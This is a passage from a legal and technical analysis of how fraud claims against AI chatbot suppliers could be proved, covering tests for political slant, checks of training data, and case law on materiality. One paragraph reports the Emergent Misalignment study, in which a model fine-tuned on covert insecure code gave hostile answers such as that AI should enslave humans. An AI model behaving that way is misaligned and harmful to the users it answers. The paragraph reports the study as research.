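The supplier's certificate is a single statement about the rate of partisan answers in a whole population, so a random sample is direct evidence of whether it is true. The plaintiff does not need to identify every partisan answer. The main objection to sampling in the healthcare cases therefore does not apply. In those cases each bill is separately true or false, and a sample does not show which of the unexamined bills are false. Sampling would be more controversial if the supplier had certified each answer individually, or if the agency paid per answer and claimed that it owed nothing for the partisan ones.

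The supplier could still challenge the test by arguing that the questions were not random, that the grader wrongly flagged nonpartisan answers, or that the chatbot had changed since the signing. It could also hire an expert to read the 12 failures and testify that eight of them are fair summaries of the evidence. If the testimony held up, the remaining four failures in 3,000 would not refute the certificate, so the parties would again be arguing over what counts as a partisan judgment.

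## How can a claim about training practices be checked?

The agency's chatbot may answer the tax question differently each time, but its developer either trained it on the agency's emails or did not. A claim about training is therefore true or false in a simpler sense than a claim about outputs. It is usually harder to check, though, because anyone with access to the chatbot can test its answers, while most of the evidence about its training is on the developer's servers.

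Suppose the supplier adds four statements about training to its certificate.

| Statement | Records that would settle it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| "We used no government data for training" | Lists of the files in each training run; logs of access to stored prompts | Developer; cloud host |
| "Nobody intentionally embedded a partisan judgment" | Rules for selecting data; instructions to the people who rate answers; system prompts; emails | Developer; rating firms; the supplier, for anything it added |
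| "All training took place in the United States, on the data we declared" | Computing bills and job logs; contracts with rating firms; file lists | Developer; cloud host |
| "We did not train on a rival's outputs" | Origin labels on machine-written data; account records for the rival's service | Developer; the rival |

A reseller holds almost none of these records.

### No government data

The parties first need to agree on what "government data" means. GSA's March draft, which barred contractors from training on such data, defined it as everything the agency submitted to the system and everything the system produced in reply. Under that definition, a public report becomes government data when an employee uploads it, even if the developer had already copied it from the web. Finding the report in the training set would therefore not prove that the developer trained on the agency's upload,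 but finding an unpublished memo would be strong evidence that it trained on government data.

The most useful record is a manifest, which lists every file in a training run and can include a hash of each one, a short code computed from the file's contents. An auditor can hash the agency's documents and look for matches in the manifest. But changing one comma changes the hash, and developers usually clean, split and merge texts before training, so the auditor would also have to search the training text itself.

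A manifest of training data can prove that something wasn't used only if the manifest is complete. In a copyright case, Meta identified nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, as training material for its AI tool. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". A suspiciously short list suggests that items are missing but doesn't show which ones.

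Access logs help to check whether prompts were used for training, because prompts cannot enter a training run unless a person or program copies them from storage. The March draft would have required contractors to log all human access to government data and to give the agency tools to keep records of all processing. Logs of human access alone would not be enough, since an automated process could copy every conversation that a user had rated.

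### No intentional partisan judgment

According to Pullin and colleagues, GSA's June draft listed ways a contractor might introduce ideological content, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model retrieves. Each usually leaves a written record, such as the code for a filter that removes newspapers sympathetic to one party. Employees may also remember why someone added the filter.

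Training can also make a model slanted without any such decision. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a model's answers during training, to prefer true statements to false ones on everyday and scientific subjects. The reward models still scored left-leaning political statements higher on average, and the larger ones leaned further. A developer that worked sincerely on the truth-seeking principle could therefore end up with a model that falls short on neutrality.

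*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more surprising side effect of fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. An investigator who searched the training data for opinions about humanity would have found none.

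A slanted output is weak evidence of intent if honest developers often get the same slant. Suppose 60% of models lean left when their developers have no political aim, and 90% do when their developers want that result. A left lean is then only 1.5 times as likely with deliberate slanting as without it. If other evidence put the chance of deliberate slanting at 10%, the lean would raise it to 14%. A slant that is rare among other models, such as repeating one party's campaign slogans, would be stronger evidence.

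A developer that kept copies of the model from different stages of training can narrow the search for the source of a slant. If the slant appears only after fine-tuning, the cause is probably in the fine-tuning data or the raters' instructions. Someone must still read the data and instructions to find out whether the slant was deliberate.

### Training in a named country, on declared data

Checking a claim that a model was trained in the United States depends on bills, job logs and contracts, because the model's outputs contain almost no evidence of where the computers were. The result also depends on what counts as training. Vought's memorandum lets agencies ask about "any training or development" abroad, including the type of activity. If the main run took place in Iowa and a firm in Nairobi rated the model's answers, the claim leaves out foreign work that the agency may have asked about.

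The same phrase could mislead if a supplier downloaded a foreign open-weight model and fine-tuned it in Virginia. The final GSA clause has requirements on foreign control. Will reports that contractors need not pass these down for fully open models, but that this exception does not cover models that publish only their weights. An expert with access to the supplier's parameters could probably recognise the foreign model, because fine-tuning usually changes parameters only slightly.

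A claim about the data a developer says it used is easiest to check for what GSA calls a Fully Open Model. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the developer of such a model publishes its training, validation and testing datasets, along with its code and parameters. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models, so anyone can search their training texts for a particular document. A developer could still have used data that it didn't publish.

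### No training on a rival's outputs

This may be the riskiest of the four statements if read literally. The web contains a lot of text from ChatGPT and other chatbots, so almost any developer that trains on recent web pages trains on some rival's outputs. "We did not use a rival's model to generate training data" is narrower and describes something the developer can know.

The rival may hold the best evidence. Its logs can show that one customer sent millions of systematic prompts, but not what the customer did with the answers. The developer's own records of where each dataset came from would show whether the answers were used for training.

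A model's outputs can suggest what it was trained on. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Deliberate copying could explain this, but so could ordinary training on web pages where ChatGPT identifies itself. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer hides in its model's choice of words, gives better evidence. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text of which only 5% was watermarked. They could then detect that the model had been trained on watermarked text, with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000. The test works only if the developer of the copied model had watermarked its outputs before anyone copied them.

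### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers to publish some information about training, whether or not they sell to a government. Since January 1, 2026, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets before it releases a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians. The duty also covers systems released since 2022.

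The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also state when it collected the data, how it cleaned the data, and why. The law exempts military and national security systems that only federal entities can use, but this exemption would not cover a public chatbot.

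Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so a supplier that fine-tunes someone else's model may have to publish its own summary.

These summaries can do little to verify the four statements. The developer must disclose whether it used synthetic (machine-generated) data, but the law does not expressly require it to say whose model generated that data, and it does not have to say where training took place. OpenAI's summary, as Popular AI describes it, lists broad groups such as public material, data from partners and information from users, so an agency cannot tell whether "users" includes its own staff. The explanation of why a developer cleaned its data comes closest to evidence of intent, though a developer with a partisan aim would be very unlikely to disclose it. In a fraud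 case, a summary would be useful mainly for contradicting a certificate, for example if the supplier certified that it used only licensed data but the developer's website mentioned public web pages.

A more detailed law might require records that developers never kept. In June 2026 California lawmakers were considering AB 412, which would make developers identify the copyrighted works they had used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), which argues against the bill, objects that this information often does not exist. Developers can keep better records in future, but a supplier that certifies a complete list of works for an existing model may be attesting to facts that nobody knows.

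xAI has challenged AB 2013 in federal court, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product disclosures and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute argues in a brief in the case that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

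On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's training data disclosure law against xAI while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) also quotes his finding that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which is less than the likelihood of success required to block enforcement at this stage.

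xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will probably remain open even after the ruling.

### Membership inference

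Someone without access to the developer's records can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to texts they trained on. But they also give high probabilities to predictable texts they did not train on, such as standard legal notices, so better methods compare the model's probabilities with those of a second model that did not train on the text.

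The comparison can work well on a small fine-tuned model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested a new method on GPT-2, a model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles. The method identified 66.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts, so it was about 66 times as likely to flag a training text as any other text. An earlier method identified 17.5% at the same false-alarm rate.

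Membership inference attacks work much less well on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Larger models train on more data and go over it fewer times, so each text leaves a weaker trace (*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, 2025). Duan, Suri and colleagues tested models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that the attacks barely beat random guessing in most settings (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024).

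Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried a stronger method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained many comparison models, which an agency could hardly afford to do. These models had up to a billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models have. In realistic conditions, the test still ranked a random training text above a random outside text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

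The test has a reasonable chance of working if the supplier fine-tuned the chatbot on a few thousand of the agency's letters, but little chance if the developer mixed those letters into trillions of words of pre-training text.

A method that is nearly useless on a single document can give strong evidence when applied to many. Suppose it flags 2% of training texts and 1% of others. In a test of 10,000 letters, the agency should see about 100 flags if the developer used none of them and about 200 if it used them all. Chance would rarely move the lower figure by more than 20 or 30, so 200 flags would be strong evidence that the developer trained on the letters.

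This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate is 1% for letters like these. If the agency's letters are full of stock phrases, the rate might be 2%, and the 200 flags would not be evidence that the model trained on the letters. Zhang, Das and colleagues make this objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To measure the rate, a tester would need an otherwise identical model that had never trained on the letters, and nobody has one. Comparing the letters with newer ones doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups may differ in subject and vocabulary.

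### Canary strings

The agency can avoid this problem by planning ahead and using a canary, which is a random string planted in data to test later whether a model has learned it. Suppose an employee picks one string at random from a list of a million, includes it in prompts to the chatbot, and keeps the list secret. A year later, an expert ranks all million strings by the probability the model assigns them. Because the planted string was picked at random, it has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking first if the developer never trained on the prompts, so the agency knows the test's false-alarm rate.

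Canaries can fail because a large model may not learn a string that appears only a few times in its training data. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted invented sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. Long ones repeated 1,000 times were detectable, but the test ranked a planted sentence above an unplanted one only 75% of the time. Developers also routinely remove repeated text from their training data, which may remove the canaries.

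*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) presents a way to detect whether a model was trained on a collection of documents, without needing them to be repeated in the training data. The owner of the collection writes several versions of each document, publishes one and keeps the others private. If a model consistently gives the published versions higher probabilities than the private ones, it was probably trained on them. The method detected test sets that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it, though the researchers used a fairly small model.

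An agency could do something similar with 20 pairs of made-up memos, tossing a coin to decide which memo of each pair to upload. The expert would then check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the uploaded memo in at least 16 of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. Many hosted services do not provide these probabilities, however. Without them, the expert can ask the chatbot to complete a canary, which is a cruder test. The developer may have trained on the prompts even if no canary turns up, so a negative result does little to support the supplier's certificate.

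### Proofs of training

These tests check for particular texts. Proving that a developer used only the declared data requires accounting for the whole training run, from the initial random parameters to the finished model.

An auditor can check a claim about training by repeating parts of the run. The developer saves the parameters at regular intervals, along with the exact order of the data, and the auditor retrains the model over randomly chosen stretches. If the auditor arrives at nearly the same parameters, those stretches of the record are probably genuine. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) showed that checks of this kind could catch all the attacks then known from research on proving how a model was trained.

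The results can't be expected to match exactly, because of the same rounding differences that affect a model's answers, and this leaves some room for forgery. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that different data can sometimes produce almost the same change in the parameters.

Spot checks are also better at finding widespread fraud than a single breach. If the developer falsified 5% of the stretches, an auditor who repeats 60 of them has about a 95% chance of finding the fraud. If the developer used the agency's emails in one stretch out of 1,000, the same auditor has a 6% chance of finding the breach.

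An auditor who repeats the training must see the data and the parameters, which most developers treat as trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the inputs. However, these proofs are very slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

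Special hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a report of which program and files they used. The buyer then has to trust the processor's signing key. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracted such keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The keys let them forge reports, including for Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the risk is modest when a developer rents computers from an independent cloud provider, but serious when it owns the data centre and is vouching for itself.

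Even a perfect proof shows only that the developer used certain files. Someone must still search those files for government data or a rival's outputs, and the proof cannot show what the developer intended.

### After the data or the model is gone

A plaintiff can file a False Claims Act suit up to six years after the violation, and sometimes up to ten. By then the supplier may have replaced the chatbot several times, and the plaintiff can only prove how it was trained if enough evidence has survived.

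If the developer deleted the training data but kept the model, an expert can still run membership tests and look for canaries, with the error rates described above. If it deleted the model but kept the manifest, the plaintiff may be better off, because the manifest is direct evidence of which files the developer used. Saved chatbot answers are useful in a dispute about outputs, but they rarely reveal anything about training unless the chatbot repeated a canary or a passage from an unpublished document. Nobody can repeat parts of a training run if the developer did not save the parameters during training.

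If both the data and the model are gone, the plaintiff has to rely on bills, contracts, messages and witnesses, which can be enough. An email asking an engineer to add the agency's prompts to the next training run would be good evidence, especially with a reply confirming that it was done. Messages about the deletion can also matter. OpenAI deleted two datasets of pirated books before authors sued it for copyright infringement, and the authors' lawyers later sought its internal messages about why it had deleted them.

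Routine deletion is not suspicious in itself, and GSA's clause requires contractors to delete government data at the end of a contract. But once a company should expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. If it fails to take reasonable steps to do so and the lost electronic records cannot be replaced, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The judge may also tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

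A supplier can comply with the deletion duty and still keep a manifest of hashes, because the manifest does not contain the documents. The agency normally has its own copies of what it uploaded, so it could compute their hashes years later and compare them with the manifest.

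## When does a false certification matter to payment?

A plaintiff who can prove from test results or training records that the supplier's certificate was false must still prove that the falsehood was material, meaning capable of influencing payment. If the agency would have paid its $40,000 a month for the chatbot anyway, the plaintiff will probably lose.

### The *Escobar* factors

In *Escobar*, the US Supreme Court rejected both sides' simple rules on materiality. Universal Health Services wanted liability only for breaches of requirements that the government had expressly made conditions of payment. The Court replied that any reasonable supplier of guns would realise that it matters whether they shoot, even if the government forgot to specify this. The government wanted a breach to count whenever the contractor knew that it entitled the government to refuse payment. The Court called this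 view of liability "extraordinarily expansive". Under it, a clinic whose contract required American staplers would violate the False Claims Act by using foreign ones, even if the government routinely paid clinics that did so.

A minor breach is never material. For other breaches, judges weigh the evidence as a whole. The table applies the Court's factors to the agency chatbot.

| Factor | Suggests that the falsehood was material | Suggests that it was not |
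|---|---|---|
| Label | The contract calls neutrality a condition of payment | The contract attaches no consequence to it |
| Importance to the bargain | The agency wanted a chatbot to answer the public's questions about disputed policies | The false statement was about a user tutorial |
| Size of the breach | The supplier certified a slant rate of 2%, and the real rate is 12% | The real rate is 2.1% |
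| The government's conduct | Agencies consistently refuse to pay for chatbots with this fault | The agency paid in full, knowing of the fault |

The Court gave the last factor particular weight. If the government pays a particular claim in full despite actual knowledge that the contractor violated a requirement, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. If it regularly pays claims of that type despite the same knowledge, and has signalled no change in position, that is "strong evidence".

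The Court cited several common-law tests for materiality without choosing one. Under the strictest, a misrepresentation is material only if it "went to the very essence of the bargain". Under a milder one, it is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to the matter, or if the speaker had reason to know that this particular buyer did. The milder test would help an agency that cares unusually strongly about neutrality and has told its suppliers so.

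It is also unclear how certain it must be that the government would have refused to pay. Mann, in *Opinion analysis*, reads *Escobar* as requiring a falsehood so serious that the government would withhold payment. The statute's phrase "capable of influencing" is looser, and the Fifth Circuit still asks only whether the statement could have influenced the payment decision. Even under the looser test, an agency's actual conduct is usually the best guide to whether the statement could have influenced it.

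The First Circuit then applied the new standard and held that the family's complaint in *Escobar* sufficiently alleged materiality, according to Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016). The court found no evidence that the responsible agency knew of the clinic's violations when it paid. The payments in the complaint ended in July 2011, and state regulators apparently did not establish the extent of the violations until March 2012.

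### What M-26-04 labels as material

The White House budget office's memorandum M-26-04 tells agencies to label some requirements as material, and law firms have warned their clients about it. Baker Botts writes that because the office has declared compliance material, every non-compliant invoice could be a separate false claim.

Under Vought's narrower text, agencies "should" label the "relevant requirements identified in (a) and (b)" as material to both a supplier's eligibility and its payment. The stated purpose is to support termination for default when a supplier "refuses to take corrective action in identified cases of noncompliance". The paragraph does not mention the False Claims Act.

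It also does not explain what "(a) and (b)" are. They are probably the two lists of information that agencies request from suppliers, which appear just before this paragraph under the headings A and B. Another passage in the same appendix calls those lists "Sections 1(a) and 1(b)". If so, the agency labels as material the duty to supply a use policy, a model card and, on request, bias test results, but not neutrality itself.

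However, the main text of the memorandum also has paragraphs (a) and (b), which require terms on compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles in new and existing contracts, respectively. If Vought meant these paragraphs, the label covers the terms as a whole, including any promise that the model is neutral. The words "corrective action" fit this reading slightly better, because a biased model more obviously needs correcting than a missing document does. But the cross-reference in the appendix is stronger evidence, because it shows how the drafter referred to the lists.

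Under either reading, a biased answer does not necessarily endanger payment, despite common warnings that it does. If the label covers only disclosures, a slanted answer about a tax breaches no labelled requirement and matters only if it helps to show that a disclosure was false, for example that the supplier invented its bias results. If the label covers neutrality too, the memorandum still links the label to suppliers who refuse to correct a fault. An agency following this approach would report the slanted answer, wait for a fix and probably keep paying in the meantime. A supplier is in much more danger if the agency shows it a 12% slant rate and it refuses to act, then sends another invoice for a "politically neutral assistant".

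The label is also only one piece of evidence under *Escobar*, as Baker Botts acknowledges in a footnote. Because Vought wrote "should" and "relevant requirements", each agency can choose what to label, so a plaintiff must start from the contract. The government's rights under the GSA clause to suspend the chatbot or terminate the contract add little, because they show only that the government could stop paying, and the Court held that having this option is not enough to establish materiality.

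A false disclosure can be material even if nobody asked the supplier to correct anything. The agency requests bias results to decide whether a model is acceptable, so a supplier that makes them up corrupts that decision from the start.

### Agreeing in advance that a requirement is material

Executive Order 14173, which President Trump signed in January 2025, goes further than M-26-04. It directs agencies to include a term in every contract and grant stating that the recipient agrees that its compliance "in all respects" with anti-discrimination law is material to payment under the False Claims Act. The recipient must also certify that it runs no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. In March 2026, Executive Order 14398 added a clause that prohibits racially discriminatory DEI activities and states that the contractor "recognizes" that compliance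 is material.

A contractor's own certification that a requirement is material to payment is better evidence than a label the agency attaches by itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, such a certification could show both that the government meant to make payment depend on compliance and that the contractor knew this. The law firm Fox Rothschild doubts that the certification is enough to prove materiality. It thinks declaring a requirement material should have no more legal effect than calling it a condition of payment, so the government would also need to audit compliance or refuse some payments.

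*Escobar* supports the firm's view. The Court considered a hypothetical contract requiring suppliers to certify compliance with the entire US Code, and refused to treat every breach as material. A promise to obey all anti-discrimination law "in all respects" is almost as broad. A court would find it harder to dismiss an AI supplier's agreement that a slant rate above 2% is material, because that agreement concerns one measurable fact that the parties had considered.

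The Justice Department relies on the importance of the requirement as well as on the agreed label. Gibson Dunn reports that Brenna Jenny, a senior department official, argued in a February 2026 speech that compliance with anti-discrimination law is a core condition of receiving federal money at all. This argument could succeed even if the label counted for little. No court ruled on it in the first case of this kind, because IBM settled in April 2026.

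The lawsuits against these terms have mostly asked whether the government may impose them. The results were mixed as of March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them:

- A district court blocked the certification requirement in Executive Order 14173 on free speech grounds, but the Fourth Circuit lifted the order. It reasoned that the term only makes recipients certify that they obey the law, and that the First Amendment gives nobody a right to break it.
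- In a case brought by Seattle, another district court barred the government from enforcing the requirement against the city, because the executive branch had exceeded its statutory authority.
- More than 30 cities and counties, including King County in Washington, won a preliminary order against conditions on housing and transport grants. One condition contained the agreed-materiality term. The government appealed.
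- In January 2026, a judge found that a similar condition on police grants to Chicago and Saint Paul probably violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, because it was not reasonably related to the purpose of the grants.

None of these rulings decides how much an agreed label matters in a fraud case, but AI suppliers could borrow some of the arguments. In September 2025, a judge blocked several DEI conditions as too vague because recipients could not tell which ordinary activities might count as "promoting DEI". A supplier could make the same objection to "ideological dogmas". The Spending Clause argument would probably help a supplier less, since a requirement about a chatbot's quality is closely related to the purpose of buying one.

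### Harman v. Trinity Industries

A case about highway guardrails shows that the government's own conduct can outweigh a jury's view of a false certificate. Trinity Industries made the ET-Plus, a metal head for the end of a guardrail. In a head-on crash, the head flattens the rail and pushes it aside so that the rail does not pierce the car. The Federal Highway Administration reimbursed states for installing the ET-Plus only if the agency had accepted the design.

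In 2005 Trinity narrowed a channel inside the head from five inches to four and made some related changes. An internal email estimated the saving at $50,000 a year and suggested making the change without announcing it if the product's designers at Texas A&M University agreed. Trinity then sent the agency a crash-test report that did not mention the narrower channel, an omission it later called a mistake.

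Joshua Harman, a former customer and competitor of Trinity, drove across the country looking for guardrail accidents and collected several of the heads. In January 2012 he showed the agency the changes he had found. Two months later he sued under the False Claims Act, alleging that Trinity had falsely certified the product as tested and approved. In June 2014, shortly before the trial, the agency issued a memorandum stating that the ET-Plus had been continuously eligible for federal money since 2005 and still was.

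A Texas jury found for Harman anyway. The judge tripled the jury's $175 million damages award and added a penalty of $8,250 for each of 16,771 false certifications, for a total of $663,360,750.

The Fifth Circuit overturned the whole judgment for lack of materiality. Higginbotham (2017), in *United States of America, ex rel. Joshua Harman v. Trinity Industries Inc*, reasoned that the important question was what the agency knew when it issued the memorandum, regardless of who had told it. By then the agency had Harman's presentation, its own photographs and measurements of the heads, and the allegations in his lawsuit. The agency kept paying because it was not persuaded by the allegations. Harman replied that Trinity had concealed five failed crash tests, but those tests were of an experimental system that Trinity never sold.

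Higginbotham gave the agency's decision extra weight because lives depended on it, and the agency therefore had a strong incentive to reject a dangerous product. He wrote that when the government repeatedly concludes "at appropriate levels" that nobody has defrauded it, it is finding that there was no fraud rather than forgiving one.

An AI supplier could not always rely on this reasoning. The highway agency had investigated a specific allegation and answered it in writing. An accounts office that pays a monthly chatbot invoice has done nothing comparable, even if someone elsewhere in the agency has seen a complaint about bias.

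### Other rulings on continued payment

Several courts have reached similar results. In *United States ex rel. Marshall v. Woodward* (2015), two employees alleged that a company had not followed its own specifications for a helicopter part. The government investigated and kept buying the part, and the Seventh Circuit rejected the claim. In *McBride* (2017), a contractor allegedly inflated the number of soldiers using its recreation facilities. Auditors investigated and disallowed no costs, and the contractor kept receiving a fee for exceptional performance. The D.C. Circuit treated this as very strong evidence against materiality. Baker Botts cites *Folliard v. Comstor* (2018), in which a Washington trial court held that breaches of a trade law were not material because the government knew of them and kept buying.

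But continued payment does not always defeat a claim. In *Campie* (2017), a whistleblower alleged that the drug maker Gilead had used an unapproved Chinese supplier for an ingredient of its HIV drugs. The government kept paying for the drugs after it learned of this. The Ninth Circuit still let the case proceed, because Gilead might have obtained its approval by fraud and the government might have had other reasons to leave the approval in place. Gilead had also stopped using the unapproved supplier by the time of the later payments, so those payments showed little about whether the government would have knowingly paid for the earlier drugs.

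In later decisions, courts have examined what the government knew and whether it could have refused to pay. In *Bibby v. Mortgage Investors Corporation* (2021), a lender had allegedly charged veterans prohibited fees on government-guaranteed loans. The Department of Veterans Affairs knew of such violations and kept honouring the guarantees, but the law required this once other investors had bought the loans. The Eleventh Circuit therefore also considered the department's other responses, such as stricter audits, and left materiality to a jury. In 2023 the Third Circuit revived the hospice case *Care Alternatives* for a second time. The trial judge had treated Medicare's continued payments as decisive, although the parties still disputed whether the government had actually known about the company's inadequate records.

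State law may develop in the same direction. According to Gibson Dunn, Minnesota legislators introduced a bill in April 2026 under which paying a claim despite knowing of fraud would not by itself decide materiality. This is close to *Escobar*, which treats such payment as very strong but not conclusive evidence that a requirement is not material.

### Do agencies accept errors from AI?

Fina and Suzor describe a likely defence for AI suppliers, which is that agencies buy AI knowing it is sometimes unreliable. If an agency has implicitly accepted some inaccuracy, a supplier's false claim about the model's performance may not have affected the agency's decision to pay. The guardrail case offers some support for this defence because the government had knowingly bought an imperfect product. Higginbotham stressed that no guardrail can protect every vehicle at every speed and angle.

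This defence works against a plaintiff who complains only that the chatbot makes mistakes, but it is much weaker when the supplier has misstated the error rate. Suppose the agency accepts a slant rate of 2%, so it expects about 2,000 slanted answers in 100,000. If the real rate is 12%, it gets about 12,000, and it never agreed to the extra 10,000. *Escobar* refers to payment with actual knowledge that the contractor violated certain requirements. An agency can know that all chatbots make mistakes without knowing that this supplier's certificate is false.

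A buyer who expects errors may care more about the error rate. No supplier can offer a perfect model, so the agency needs the rate to compare bids and plan its staffing. If an employee needs ten minutes to correct each slanted answer, correcting 2,000 a month would take about two full-time employees, and correcting 12,000 would take about twelve. An agency that knew the true figure might have demanded a lower price or bought another product. The statute's wording is broad enough to cover a falsehood that could have reduced the payment, although Fina and Suzor describe a falsehood as material only if the government would have refused to pay.

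The defence is stronger in some cases. If the supplier said only that its model was "highly accurate", the agency may have had no particular rate in mind. A real rate of 2.1% instead of 2% means 100 extra slanted answers in 100,000, which a court might well consider minor. And if the agency ran its own pilot, measured a rate of 12% and bought the chatbot anyway, it accepted that rate even though the certified rate was lower.

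### When the agency's own tests reveal the fault

The GSA clause lets the government test a model for bias after buying it. Suppose the supplier has certified a slant rate below 2%, but the agency's own benchmark finds 12% in the seventh month. The agency keeps paying in full until the end of the year.

The supplier would argue that the later payments prove the rate never mattered. This argument is strong for the invoices the agency paid after the test. The agency paid the earlier invoices without knowing the result, so *Escobar*'s strongest inference does not apply directly to them. But the later payments are still some evidence that the agency would have paid the earlier invoices even if it had known.

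The plaintiff could respond in several ways. The benchmark might have used emotionally charged prompts, while the certificate covered ordinary questions from the public. The agency would then have known that the model did badly on the benchmark, but not that the certificate was false. The contracting officer who approved the invoices might also never have seen the result because it stayed with a technical team. Or the agency might have kept paying because it had no replacement ready and did not want the public to lose the service. *Bibby* suggests that a court should consider such constraints.

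The agency's other actions would therefore matter. If it sent the supplier a written notice, demanded a correction and reserved its right to recover the money, its payments would be weak evidence that it did not care. If it filed the result away and renewed the contract, a plaintiff would struggle to explain why. An agency that had the right to test but never did had no actual knowledge of the fault, so its payments would prove little either way.

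Secret benchmarks also create a problem for the supplier, which may not learn until a lawsuit that the agency had found the fault and paid anyway. That fact could be the supplier's best defence. ACT, the app developers' association, asked GSA to give contractors a fixed, high-level description of its benchmarks when the contract is made. The description would also help show which measures the agency considered important before any dispute began.

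A supplier can create this evidence itself by reporting the fault. The GSA clause already requires notice of changes that materially increase bias. If the supplier gives the agency the 12% result and the agency pays the next invoice in full, the supplier is much better protected than if it had stayed silent. The report does not excuse earlier false statements, but it makes later payments hard to attribute to deception.

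### Materiality when the lie won the contract

In a fraudulent inducement claim, the question is whether the falsehood could have influenced the award of the contract. The agency's scoring sheets may be better evidence of this than its payment records. Vought notes in a footnote to M-26-04 that agencies may use suppliers' disclosures to evaluate bids if the solicitation includes relevant criteria. Suppose an agency awards 20 of its 100 points for low bias, and a supplier reports a slant rate of 1% when its own test found 12%. The supplier wins by three points. If it would have scored ten points lower with the true result, another bidder would have won.

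Continued payment is weaker evidence of whether a false certification mattered once an agency has trained its staff and connected its website to a chatbot, because the agency may keep a product it would not have chosen. A decision to renew is stronger evidence, since the agency can then choose again.

Fox Rothschild cites *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) for the point that fraudulent inducement also requires materiality. *Kousisis* was a criminal wire fraud case, so it does not directly interpret the False Claims Act. A painting contractor had won public work in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed paperwork along. The painting was satisfactory. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant meant to cause the victim an economic loss. By the same logic, an AI supplier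 that lied to win a contract could still face a wire fraud charge even if its chatbot was worth the price.

The defendants in *Kousisis* did not contest materiality before the Supreme Court, so the Court did not decide how central to the bargain a lie must be. Justice Thomas, who wrote *Escobar*, doubted in a separate opinion that the promise about the disadvantaged business was material. If later courts require a lie to go to the essence of the bargain, a supplier could argue that the agency was mainly buying answers about forms and opening hours, and that neutrality on taxes was a side condition. That argument would be hard to make if the supplier had won the contract on its bias score.

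## What must the contractor have known?

A supplier that won the chatbot contract with a false bias score is liable under the False Claims Act only if it acted "knowingly". This legal term covers suppliers that lied and some that avoided finding out whether their certificate was true, but it does not cover honest mistakes.

### The three mental states

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* (2020), a person acts knowingly if they have actual knowledge of the information, or act in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of its truth or falsity. The Act does not require intent to defraud, so a supplier that knows its certificate is false can be liable even if it meant the agency no harm.

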